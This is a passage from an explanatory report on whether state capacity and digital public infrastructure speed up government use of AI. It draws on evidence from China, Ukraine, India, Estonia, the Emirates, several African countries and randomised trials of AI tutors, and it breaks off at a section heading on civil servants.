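Officials also count tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. Zhu reports in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* that China's daily use rose from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026). That is about 357,000 tokens a day for every person in China. Reading that many words at 250 words a minute would take almost 24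 hours, so much of the total must come from software running on its own, such as agents that reread long documents at every step.

The growth is also hard to interpret. Token use rose by 40% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 250% in the next three months. Either agents spread extremely fast or officials began to count more kinds of use. More than half of the calls came from Beijing, which has less than 2% of China's population, so the figure probably reflects where companies run their models rather than where users live.

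Companies can use many tokens without benefiting much. In Yicai Global's *China's Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens*, Zhang Yi, who heads the market research firm iiMedia Research, says some companies use AI for low-value routine work, which raises their token use but barely lowers their costs.

Chinese local governments rushed to use AI after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Within weeks, the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou was urging officials to master models like DeepSeek's and use them in decisions, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). By late March, at least 72 local governments had deployed DeepSeek, according to Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025).

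Thome also found that most of this use was in customer and business services and that many places lacked the computing power and energy to do more. Sheehan cites a later assessment, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, that adoption by local governments and state-owned companies was "shallow, narrow, and slow". Chinese officials are clearly willing to install models quickly, but we cannot tell from the number of deployments whether clerks then handle cases differently.

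### How a natural experiment works

Wei (2026) reports on an official survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei, in eastern China, that attributes marked results to the city's policies. Because the survey covers only one city, it cannot show how much AI those firms would have adopted without the policies.

A natural experiment adds a comparison. Suppose that a government makes one city a pilot for AI in factories and leaves a similar city alone. Researchers then measure the share of factories that use AI in both cities, before and after:

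| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot city | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| Comparison city | 12% | 22% | 10 points |

effect of the policy = 18 − 10 = 8 points

The pilot city's change alone would suggest an effect of 18 points, and the gap in final shares alone would suggest 16. Subtracting the comparison city's change from the pilot city's removes both the pilot city's head start and the growth the two cities shared. Economists call this method difference in differences.

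The method works only if both cities would have grown by the same amount without the policy. Governments tend to choose promising places as pilots, so this assumption often fails. If the pilot city had gained 5 points more than the other city in the period before the policy, and would have done so again without it, the policy's effect would be 3 points instead of 8. Researchers therefore check whether the two cities were growing at the same pace beforehand.

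The method also fails if the policy moves activity from one place to the other. Suppose that each city starts with 100 AI companies and would have had 120 without the policy, but a subsidy persuades 30 of them to move to the pilot city:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot city | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Comparison city | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Both cities | 200 | 240 | +40 |

The calculation gives an effect of 60 companies. But the two cities together have 240, the same number they would have had without the subsidy, so the country has gained none.

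AI Plus itself is hard to study as a natural experiment because the State Council sent the plan to every province on the same day, leaving no part of China as a comparison. Researchers could compare cities that responded early with cities that responded late, but the early ones are probably richer and more interested in AI. Singer (2025) predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* that the plan would not work, and in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* he suggests that Western governments treat China as a live experiment in spreading AI. The better evidence so far, however, comes from earlier and narrower policies.

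### Police contracts and facial recognition

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* whether Chinese companies create more commercial AI products after they gain access to government data. They identified 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the companies, the first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a local police department. A company needs the agency's data to do this work. In 2018, for example, the police in one city in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

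Beraja and colleagues could not observe how much data each company received, so they used the number of police and other government cameras per resident as a proxy. They called a contract data-rich if the area had more cameras per resident than the median. By this definition, 387 companies started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. They compared each company before and after its first contract, then compared the two groups' changes. Both groups won police contracts, so the benefits of having the police as a customer should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the data.

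Beraja and colleagues counted the commercial products that companies registered with the government. The table shows how many more they had than just before their first contract:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich contract | 3.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Data-scarce contract | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

After three years, the data-rich contracts had led to about 1.9 extra commercial products per company, a 20.2% increase over the pre-contract level. The standard error is 0.55, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.9. The companies also made 2.9 more products for governments than the other group did, so public work had not crowded out commercial work.

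Companies did not receive these contracts at random. Those with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital, and had already made an average of 10.1 commercial products, compared with 8.8 in the other group. Data-rich contracts also attracted more bidders and lower bids, presumably because companies wanted the data. Comparing each company with its own past removes fixed differences like these, but some companies may still have won data-rich contracts just as they were about to grow faster.

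Beraja and colleagues tested for this and other problems. They found no difference between the groups' growth before the contracts. The result held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, when they looked at companies that won their first contract outside their home province, and when they accounted for local wealth and the size and content of the contracts. One weakness is that the algorithm that sorted products by intended customer was right in only 72% of the cases they checked by hand, although stricter sorting barely changed the estimate.

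The outcome is registered software, which is closer to real activity than a patent but does not measure use, so the study cannot show how many shops installed the facial recognition systems these companies offered. Some of the gain may also have come from other companies' losses, since a company with better data can win their customers. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to selected companies could discourage new ones from entering the market.

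The Chinese state could run dense camera networks, buy complicated software and manage the contracts, and this helped companies build better AI. Government capacity can therefore improve a country's models, so the two are not fully separate explanations for which countries benefit first. The effect may be weaker for chatbots, which companies train largely on text from the internet, than for facial recognition, where the police had data that no company could easily collect. It also comes with harms that a count of products leaves out, above all the surveillance that produced the data.

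### AI pilot zones and smart cities

In 2019 China's science ministry began to designate cities as pilot zones for AI, and by the end of 2021 it had named 18, including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Because the zones started at different times, some researchers treat them as natural experiments. But these cities were already ahead. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (Rech, Musa et al., 2025) notes that pilot zones lie in advanced regions such as Guangdong and Zhejiang. Comparing Hangzhou with a poor inland city would therefore overstate the policy's effect, because the difference would include growth that Hangzhou's software companies would have achieved anyway.

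The other problem is how researchers measure AI adoption. Many count AI-related words in companies' annual reports. Rech and colleagues use such a measure to predict which companies will get into financial trouble, and they openly treat it as a rough proxy. Their list has 72 terms, which include "big data analytics" as well as "machine learning", and their score is

AI score = ln(1 + number of AI terms)

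A company that goes from no mentions of AI to nine raises its score by 2.3. Going from nine to 19 adds only another 0.7. The score rises most when a company first starts to write about AI, which may mean that it has started to use AI or that its public relations staff have noticed that the government favors it. Rech and colleagues warn that pressure from above can lead companies to adopt AI symbolically or to relabel what they already do.

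Patents are also a poor measure of use. Chinese local governments pay companies for patents, with higher payments for invention patents than for other kinds. If a pilot zone raises these payments, AI patents will increase even if nobody uses the inventions. Rech and colleagues link the jump in AI patents around 2019 and 2020 to the 2017 national plan and to provincial subsidies and targets.

Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Rech and colleagues, found that AI adoption by Chinese listed companies had no association with gross operational efficiency and a negative one with net operational efficiency. Much of the adoption may have been symbolic, or the companies may have been bearing the early costs of reorganising, as the first electrified factories did.

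By 2015, China's housing ministry had named nearly 300 smart-city pilots, many more than the AI zones. The pilots typically installed sensors and put city data on shared platforms. Their larger number makes it easier to find comparable cities. But most began long before chatbots, so researchers can use them to study the effects of digital infrastructure but not how quickly a city adopts today's AI.

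Andrea Caragliu and Chiara Del Bo tested a similar idea on 309 European metropolitan areas in *Smart innovative cities* (2019). They matched cities that pursued smart-city policies more actively than average with similar cities that did not, and found that the active ones had more patents, especially in high technology. Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can measure, so the result could reflect something unmeasured, such as an energetic mayor who both adopts the policies and attracts inventors.

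A British subsidy for factory machinery allows a cleaner test, although the machinery was not AI. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo et al., 2019) uses changes in European Union rules about which areas could receive the subsidy, so companies' plans did not determine who qualified. When the maximum subsidy in an area rose by 10 percentage points, manufacturing employment there rose by about 10%. Only small companies expanded, while large ones took the money without doing more, and productivity did not improve. Subsidies for robots or AI software might similarly lead small firms to buy more equipment without necessarily getting more out of it.

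### Waste or learning

The strongest evidence of waste in China's recent AI policy concerns computing power. *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an investigation by 瞭望, a weekly magazine of the Xinhua news agency, found that cities were outbidding each other with vouchers that pay part of a company's computing costs. One southern city offered up to 10 million yuan a year per company, while a provincial capital in the north-east offered up to 1 million. A manufacturing city in the Yangtze River Delta had little local demand for computing power but copied its neighbours' vouchers, and could not give all of them away. Elsewhere, local demand was less than a third of the capacity of a large new computing centre.

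The vouchers also draw companies from elsewhere. A software company from Jiangsu province set up a joint venture in Shanghai, partly because of the subsidies, and some companies open branches just to collect the money. A chip-design software company moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026, but its deputy general manager said that the surrounding industry and the chance to test products mattered more than help with computing costs. Whatever the reason for the move, Shanghai gained a company that Suzhou lost, as in the invented example, and a study of Shanghai alone would count this as growth.

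DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the same pattern in data centres, which local governments rushed to build to meet targets, often without regard to demand. Much of the spending after AI Plus has therefore gone into building, although AI Plus is mainly about using AI. One example is Beijing's first "token factory", a data centre that sells the output of AI models instead of renting out its chips. The new national plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go.

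Sheehan argues that such campaigns can still work. Many individual projects that followed the 2017 plan were wasteful, but he thinks the campaign as a whole sped up China's AI industry. He saw a similar effect from Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that he followed as a journalist in China. If a technology is useful in enough places, some companies will learn how to use it from the many experiments, and others can copy them without paying for experiments of their own.

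Whether this pays depends on how many companies copy. Suppose that a city spends 10 million yuan on a pilot project that has a one in ten chance of producing a method other factories can use, and each factory that copies it saves 100,000 yuan. The pilot breaks even when

0.1 × number of factories × 100,000 yuan = 10 million yuan

which gives 1,000 factories. A method for inspecting steel might reach that many factories across China, but probably not within one city. The city therefore pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes elsewhere, and its officials have more reason to want a visible project than a useful one. If 50 cities run the same pilot, the country also pays 50 times to learn the same thing.

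The national pilot bases that the State Council promised in AI Plus could reduce this duplication, since they are supposed to test solutions and turn the results into standards. Xinhua reports that China now has more than 30. One in Jinan, run by the industrial software company Inspur Yunzhou, plans 20 demonstration projects that other companies can copy, though it is too early to know how many will.

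Sheehan doubts the old method will work as well this time. Local governments' revenue fell from about 25% of national output in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, mostly because they earn less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also harder to add to a business than the mobile payments and online orders that spread during Internet Plus. But he notes that the cities likely to lead, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, still have more money than most. If only rich cities can afford to experiment, AI Plus may work well there while widening the gap with the rest of the country.

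### Does any study compare capacity with model quality?

None of these studies directly compares state capacity with model quality, and most could not have. Beraja and colleagues compared companies in the same country and controlled for any change that affected all of them in a given period. This helps isolate the effect of the contracts, but it also removes the effect of better algorithms that every company could use. Comparisons of pilot cities with other cities have the same limitation, since new models reach both at about the same time.

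*Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making* (Zhenyu Wang, 2025) compares governments in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. Wang argues that competition to develop national AI makes states stronger, because they have to raise money, coordinate companies and gather information. In his account, as in Mann's history, technology makes the state more capable, whereas the claim being tested is that capable states speed up the use of AI. All four countries he chose had increased their capacity, so the comparison cannot show what happens in a country that did not.

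DeepSeek's release in January 2025 might allow a direct comparison. All Chinese cities got the same much better model at the same time, but their governments differed in competence. Suppose that researchers had rated city governments before the release and then measured how many offices used AI every week:

| | Before | After, if the model decides | After, if government also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
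| Capable governments | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Less capable governments | 10% | 30% | 15% |

If use rose by 20 points everywhere, the better model would explain the rise. If it rose by 20 points under capable governments and by 5 under the others, the same model would have had four times the effect where the government was capable. Researchers would still have to compare cities with similar incomes and industries, and they would need figures on weekly use that are comparable across cities, which token counts and penetration rates do not provide.

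## Case studies of AI on digital public infrastructure

Until somebody makes that comparison, individual projects are the best evidence of how a government's earlier work might speed up its use of AI. Several governments have added AI to digital systems they began building years before ChatGPT. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls such systems digital public infrastructure, meaning reusable building blocks that any agency can connect to. They include digital identity, electronic signatures, payments, official registers and a way for agencies to exchange data. A clinic and a tax office can then use the same system to check someone's identity instead of each building its own.

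### One benefit claim, step by step

Suppose that a woman tells an AI agent on a government website that she has just had a baby, that her pay has dropped and that she needs help. In a country with all the building blocks, her claim could go like this:

1. She logs in with her digital identity, which distinguishes her from everyone else with the same name.
2. The agent works out that she may qualify for child benefit and asks permission to look up her income and the baby's birth record. She agrees, and the system records exactly what she agreed to.
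3. The agent requests both records through the data exchange. The tax office's database returns her income, and the civil register confirms the birth.
4. Ordinary software applies the benefit's rules to the records, and the benefits office signs the decision electronically.
5. The payment system sends the money to the bank account linked to her identity.
6. The system logs every request, so she or an auditor can later check who looked at what.

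The AI model is essential only in the second step, where it turns a vague question into a claim for a particular benefit. A good government website could have done the rest in 2010, though only for people who knew which benefit to look for. If a building block is missing, the woman or a clerk has to do that part by hand:

| Missing block | What the agent can still do | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
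| Digital identity | Explain the rules and draft the form | She takes the form and her papers to an office |
| Consent, and proof that the agent may act for her | Tell her where to click | She logs in to each agency and makes every request herself |
| Data exchange | Fill in the form from her answers | She collects certificates from two offices, and a clerk checks them |
| Payments | Complete the claim | A clerk arranges a transfer, or she collects cash |

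Earlier state investment in digital infrastructure could speed up the use of AI by letting a system carry out decisions it could otherwise only recommend. Links between agencies also spread mistakes quickly, as in the Netherlands, where an automated check for welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people.

The full process works only for people who have every block. Suppose that 95% of new parents have a digital identity, 80% have a phone that can run the agent, 90% have a linked bank account, and the data exchange finds the right records for 70%. If these gaps are unrelated, the share who can claim this way is

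0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

If the same people are missing at every step, the share reaches its maximum of 70%. Finding the right records for 90% of parents would raise the share from 48% to 62%, while a more capable chatbot would leave it at 48%.

Better AI models can still help build the infrastructure, since many records are missing from it only because they are on paper. The World Bank cites a study in which generative AI digitised large tables at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, and the share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4% to 0.35%. A country that starts now could therefore digitise its archives much faster than the pioneers did, but it would still have to enrol people in an identity system and pass a law on who may see which records.

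### Ukraine's assistant

Ukraine launched Diia, an app and website for public services, in 2020. The app now has about 24 million users. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, parliament lifted a ban on keeping government data in the cloud, and officials moved more than 100 state registers to international providers. According to the World Bank, this kept services running while the war destroyed equipment in Ukraine.

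In June 2025 the digital ministry put a chatbot based on ChatGPT on Diia's support channels. In its first month it closed 52% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a human operator, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in “Diia” are already processed*. A closed request does not always mean the problem was solved, since some people give up.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation added Diia.AI, an assistant that can complete a service inside a chat, to the Diia government services website on 1 September 2025. It could advise on more than 150 services but complete only one, issuing income certificates. In its first weeks, more than 35,000 people used it and it issued more than 1,000 certificates, according to dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*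 (2026) reports more than 200,000 users and 6,000 certificates by March. Both sources' figures work out to about three certificates per 100 users. The other users may have got useful advice or only been curious.

On 14 May 2026 the ministry added Diia.AI to the phone app, where it could issue certificates of residence for adults and children and help people pay traffic fines. The ministry says 3 million people used it there in the first month, which would be one in eight of the app's users. The website version had reached about 350,000 people in its first nine months (EconoTimes, *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*, 2026).

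The ministry gained millions of users by putting an assistant in an app people already used, which is good evidence that an existing system can speed up adoption. But the two counts may not measure the same thing. The app's assistant messages people when they get a fine, so the ministry may have counted some people who only opened the message.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation explains in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that the assistant provides a payment link for fines, but the person still has to pay. It therefore stops just before the payment step in the benefit example. The ministry also wants Diia to offer people benefits that the registers show they qualify for, before they ask. InternetUA reported in August that the ministry planned the first such service for the end of 2026.

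Diia.AI runs on Google's Gemini, so Ukraine did not need its own frontier model to become one of the first countries with such an assistant. But the service depends on an American company's willingness to keep supplying the model. Partly for that reason, the ministry is developing a Ukrainian model, Siaivo, with the phone company Kyivstar.

The war may have mattered as much as the infrastructure. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, says that pressure to keep services running has accelerated adoption. Estimates of the benefit are also hard to check. According to razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app* (2026), the method behind a claim that Diia saves 160 hryvnias for every hryvnia invested is not fully public.

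### India's identity numbers, payments and weather forecasts

India has most of the building blocks of digital public infrastructure in place on a much larger scale. Since 2010 it has given more than 1.3 billion people an Aadhaar number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016, lets people send money between bank accounts by phone, and it passed 20 billion payments a month in August 2025. The government pays many benefits directly into Aadhaar-linked accounts. India has also designed a standard way for people to grant and withdraw consent to share particular data. The World Bank contrasts this with agencies negotiating each exchange separately.

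Bhashini, which India's government launched in 2022, translates text and speech between Indian languages. A department that connects to it can take a spoken question in Odia from someone who cannot read. The government reports how many translations and transcriptions Bhashini has performed, but these totals do not show how many people it has helped.

India's payment network, UPI, is an example of older infrastructure supporting a new use of AI. In October 2025 the organisation that runs UPI started a pilot with OpenAI and the Indian company Razorpay to let people shop and pay inside ChatGPT. OpenAI did not have to build a payment network for India because UPI already connected almost every bank there.

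India's best-known use of AI for the public in 2025 did not need this infrastructure. Farmers who sow at the first rain can lose their seed if the monsoon then pauses, so they benefit from a forecast of when the steady rains will start. That summer the agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* (2025). Precision Development, a non-profit, designed the messages and tested them with farmers.

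Both AI models came from outside India. A team led by the University of Chicago compared several and chose Google's NeuralGCM, which combines atmospheric physics with machine learning, and a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The team then blended the two with historical rainfall records from the India Meteorological Department, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. In an earlier round, the ministry had reached 9.45 million farmers by text message through its existing m-Kisan system.

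The forecasts therefore support the claim that a government can benefit from foreign models if it adapts them. But the infrastructure that mattered was a list of farmers' phone numbers and a long rainfall record. People don't usually call either of these digital public infrastructure, although the state took years to collect both.

Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that 90% of farmers surveyed by phone after the earlier round found the forecasts useful for deciding what to plant and when. That figure may be too high, because people tend to be polite about a free service, especially to an organisation that helps provide it.

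The World Bank cites better evidence from a study in the state of Telangana, where giving farmers a monsoon forecast produced benefits more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes. That forecast came from a method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not from the AI models of 2025. The study makes it plausible that the 38 million messages helped, but it does not measure how much.

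### Estonia's schools and the Emirates' plans

Estonia is the usual model for the data exchange step. Since 2001 its agencies have queried each other's databases through a system called X-Road, while each agency keeps its own data. Estonia, Finland and Iceland now own and run X-Road jointly.

In February 2025 Estonia announced AI Leap, a programme to give upper secondary schools AI tools and train their teachers to use them. It planned to start that September with about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, a large share of the age group. Pupils don't need X-Road, Estonia's system for linking databases, to use a chatbot. The programme relies more on Tiger Leap, which began bringing computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the late 1990s, and on a government that could negotiate with AI companies for the whole country. AI Leap is therefore evidence that state capacity is valuable, but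 it offers hardly any evidence about the value of linking databases.

The United Arab Emirates has the highest share of people using AI and some of the most ambitious plans. In January 2025 the emirate of Abu Dhabi said it would spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) by 2027 to become the first government to use AI throughout its operations, with more than 200 AI systems. It already offered services from many offices through one app, TAMM, and in October 2025 it added an assistant for routine tasks such as renewing licences and paying bills.

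The federal government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. Kyslyi cites this target as an example for Ukraine in the RBC-Ukraine column *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026). As with China's AI Plus targets, it is unclear what total the half refers to. A ministry could count a service once an agent answers questions about it, or only once the agent can complete it.

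Most of the progress that outsiders can confirm is administrative. The World Bank reports that federal bodies have appointed AI executives and that a single authority now covers AI, data and digital government. This could make a real difference, because somebody now has the power to tell two ministries to connect their databases. But residents would notice an improvement only if services got better, for example if permits arrived sooner, and counts of AI systems don't measure that.

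### What holds poorer governments back

The World Bank surveyed 57 governments about their use of AI. For internal use, the obstacle they named most often was the quality and availability of data. For services to the public, poorer governments also named skills, internet access and languages, and more than three quarters said AI worked too poorly in local languages. No low-income country in the survey had bought generative AI licences for its whole administration. Poorer governments were less likely than richer ones to connect their AI projects to digital identity, payments or data exchange.

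The World Bank says reliable electricity, internet access and good schools arguably matter more than shared data and affordable computing. This fits the finding that a lack of electricity, internet access and basic digital skills accounts for most of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. A government without these basics would probably gain little by copying X-Road first.

Kenya's courts show what a modest system can do. They send some disputes to mediators, and officials used to choose each mediator by phone and spreadsheet, which could take ten days. The courts first moved this work to an online platform, Cadaster. The platform's data showed bottlenecks, and researchers then helped the courts write an algorithm that suggests a mediator for each case. The system now handles more than 10,000 cases a year with more than 1,500 mediators. Most cases get a mediator within a day,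 and a court officer still makes the final choice.

In this case the earlier investment clearly made the AI possible. How much the AI improves justice is less certain. The World Bank reports a forecast that the algorithm will raise the share of disputes resolved by up to 8% over time.

Few people use chatbots in Rwanda, a low-income country, but its government is preparing AI for community health workers, who could use it to help many others. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 medical questions from 101 of these workers in four districts. They compared answers from five AI models with those of local clinicians. According to a summary by CHW Central (2026), the models generally gave better answers at a much lower cost, but did slightly worse in the local language.

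By the end of 2024, Rwanda had also given 1,500 health workers a phone app that guides them through the national rules for treating common illnesses. Rwanda could add a chatbot to such an app without building a new distribution system. But the comparison tested only answers, so it cannot show whether patients recovered faster or whether health workers would follow the advice.

### Strong infrastructure with little AI use, and the reverse

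Indians use Claude about a quarter as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. If digital public infrastructure were the main driver of AI use, India should be near the top. Aadhaar and UPI cannot make up for low incomes, and a person can have both without owning a smartphone.

Denmark and the United States are both rich, so poverty does not complicate a comparison of their AI use. Nearly all Danish adults have a digital identity, and the state pays benefits into their registered accounts. The United States has no national digital identity, and its federal and state agencies run many separate systems. Yet the two countries had almost identical shares of AI users in early 2026.

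People can also use AI without help from government, even at work. The World Bank cites a survey of 560 judges and other court staff in 96 countries, in which 44% had used AI in their jobs but only 9% had received guidance on it. A judge who pastes a case file into a free chatbot counts as an AI user, even though this may leak private data.

These comparisons count against the idea that digital public infrastructure determines how many people use AI. They are a less fair test of the benefit example, because everyday uses of a chatbot, such as asking for a recipe, don't require a government database. A better test would measure how well AI can deal with government itself, which the World Bank tried to do in 166 countries. It asked four leading AI models questions about 20 public services and had AI agents try to navigate government websites.

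Countries that scored highly on a United Nations index of online government also did well on the questions, but the index was much worse at predicting how well the agents did. The agents' success depended mostly on how each website was built, including whether it had stable links and readable text instead of scanned images, and on whether its security software blocked them.

Decades of investment may therefore matter less at this stage than a few recent decisions by a web team, many of which are easy to reverse. However, the agents only had to navigate websites. An agent that must claim a benefit on someone's behalf also needs identity and data systems, and on that task Estonia or India might do much better than a country with a well-organized website but no registers.

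Language also affected the results. Countries where English is the main official language scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on the questions than others with similar incomes and online services. Most countries scored between about 6 and 10. Rwanda, Kenya and India did well for their incomes. Some of what looks like good digital government in these countries may be due to the models having learned English best.

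### Launches, use and benefit

Governments usually announce launches, sometimes report use and seldom measure benefit:

| Project | Launch | Use | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI on the website | September 2025 | about 350,000 people by June 2026 | more than 6,000 certificates by March 2026, time saved unknown |
| Diia.AI in the app | May 2026 | 3 million people in the first month | not measured |
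| India's AI monsoon forecasts | summer 2025 | sent to 38 million farmers | not measured, but an older forecast helped in Telangana |
| Kenya's mediator algorithm | in use by 2026 | more than 10,000 cases a year | a mediator within a day for most cases, where it used to take up to ten |
| Federal AI agents in the Emirates | target of half of operations in two years | not published | not measured |

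Even the figures in the use column measure different things. The 38 million farmers include any who deleted the text messages unread, while the algorithm processed every one of Kenya's cases.

The larger problem with success stories is selection bias. Most of the figures above come from the ministry or organisation that ran the project. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry in an international catalogue of AI policies, came from Ukraine's national contact point. Governments that tried to build an assistant and gave up have little reason to submit an entry.

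During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. Researchers trained an AI system to estimate poverty from mobile phone records and satellite images, and the government sent money to the phones of the people the system ranked poorest. The system missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than selecting whole areas would have. Taken alone, this result would suggest that AI can replace a missing register.

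In Bangladesh, researchers then tested a similar method on a programme for the poorest 21% of households. They compared it with the usual survey of what each household owns:

| Method | Share of poor households found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% |
| Phone records | 32% |
| Survey of possessions | 52% |

The phone method did only modestly better than a lottery, partly because phone habits there had little to do with poverty. The researchers could not match 6% of households to any phone records. Phone data is still much cheaper to collect than a survey, so it may be worth using when a government has days to act and no other information. But a country that had adopted Togo's successful method as a permanent system would have left out about two thirds of the people it meant to help.

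Few records exist of AI projects that failed. In the World Bank's survey, 80% of poorer governments had no way to evaluate their AI projects or did only basic monitoring, such as counting users. Research is almost as scarce. One review found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 57 tested a tool for frontline health workers with real patients in poor settings, and 17 of those measured whether the tool improved care or lowered the cost of care.

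## Controlled trials of AI in schools and government offices

Controlled trials measure benefit directly, which governments seldom do when they launch a project. Researchers randomly assign a tool to some pupils, classes or offices, then compare their results with everyone else's. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a project in Arizona that shows why random assignment matters. A school district gave 6,000 pupils an AI maths tutor called Goblins, and those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But pupils who practise more may be keener on maths, and might have done better even without Goblins. Estonia's school programme is also hard to evaluate, because it reaches so much of the age group at once that few similar pupils are left for comparison.

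A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A pupil in the middle of the group who gains a quarter of a standard deviation overtakes about a tenth of the others.

A randomised trial measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the groups, which is rarely just the AI model. One group may also have had new tablets, a different lesson plan or a technician. If similar tools do well in one trial and badly in another, one possible reason is how schools organised their use. But researchers did not randomly assign trials to countries or school systems, so a comparison between trials is much weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

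### AI tutors in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half of the 48 maths classes to use Guided Learning, a study mode in the Gemini chatbot, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced a topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in both groups got the same one-day training.

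After eight weeks, the classes with Gemini were 0.26 standard deviations ahead (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

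About 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes got the 12 hours that the researchers had asked for. The report puts the gain from those 12 hours at 0.38 standard deviations, close to the average gain divided by the share of pupils who reached 12 hours:

0.258 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.37

This assumes that pupils who got fewer hours gained nothing. The report's other estimate, 0.016 standard deviations per hour, gives about 0.19 for 12 hours, which is easier to believe.

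In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in a Tennessee district for two school years. They randomly selected grades within each school. In those grades, pupils who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other grades kept their usual sessions, many of which also used practice software but no conversational AI.

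The chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, or about 0.007 per hour of practice. Khanmigo, the AI tutor, may have contributed little of that, because a separate study of Khan Academy without it had found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that practised most efficiently.

Nearly every pupil tried the AI tutor Khanmigo, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more often. The schools provided free software, lesson time and a teacher in the room, which got pupils to practise but not to write to the tutor often.

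The University of Maryland developed an AI study assistant for its 40,000 students, and its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it before the university offered it to all of them, according to Barshay. In autumn 2025 Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered from course materials the instructors selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, published by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in October 2026, compared sections of the same course. Where students had the assistant, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all 2,379 students, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

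It is hard to believe that the assistant itself did this much damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever used it. If it had harmed only its users, each of them would have lost about

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Access may have affected students in other ways, for example by making them feel free to use other chatbots for their coursework. Or the random draw may have given the assistant to instructors who marked harder, which can easily happen with only 15 instructors in each group. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The trial is therefore better evidence about what happens when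 a university switches on a chatbot and leaves its settings alone than about AI tutoring.

### Trials among civil servants

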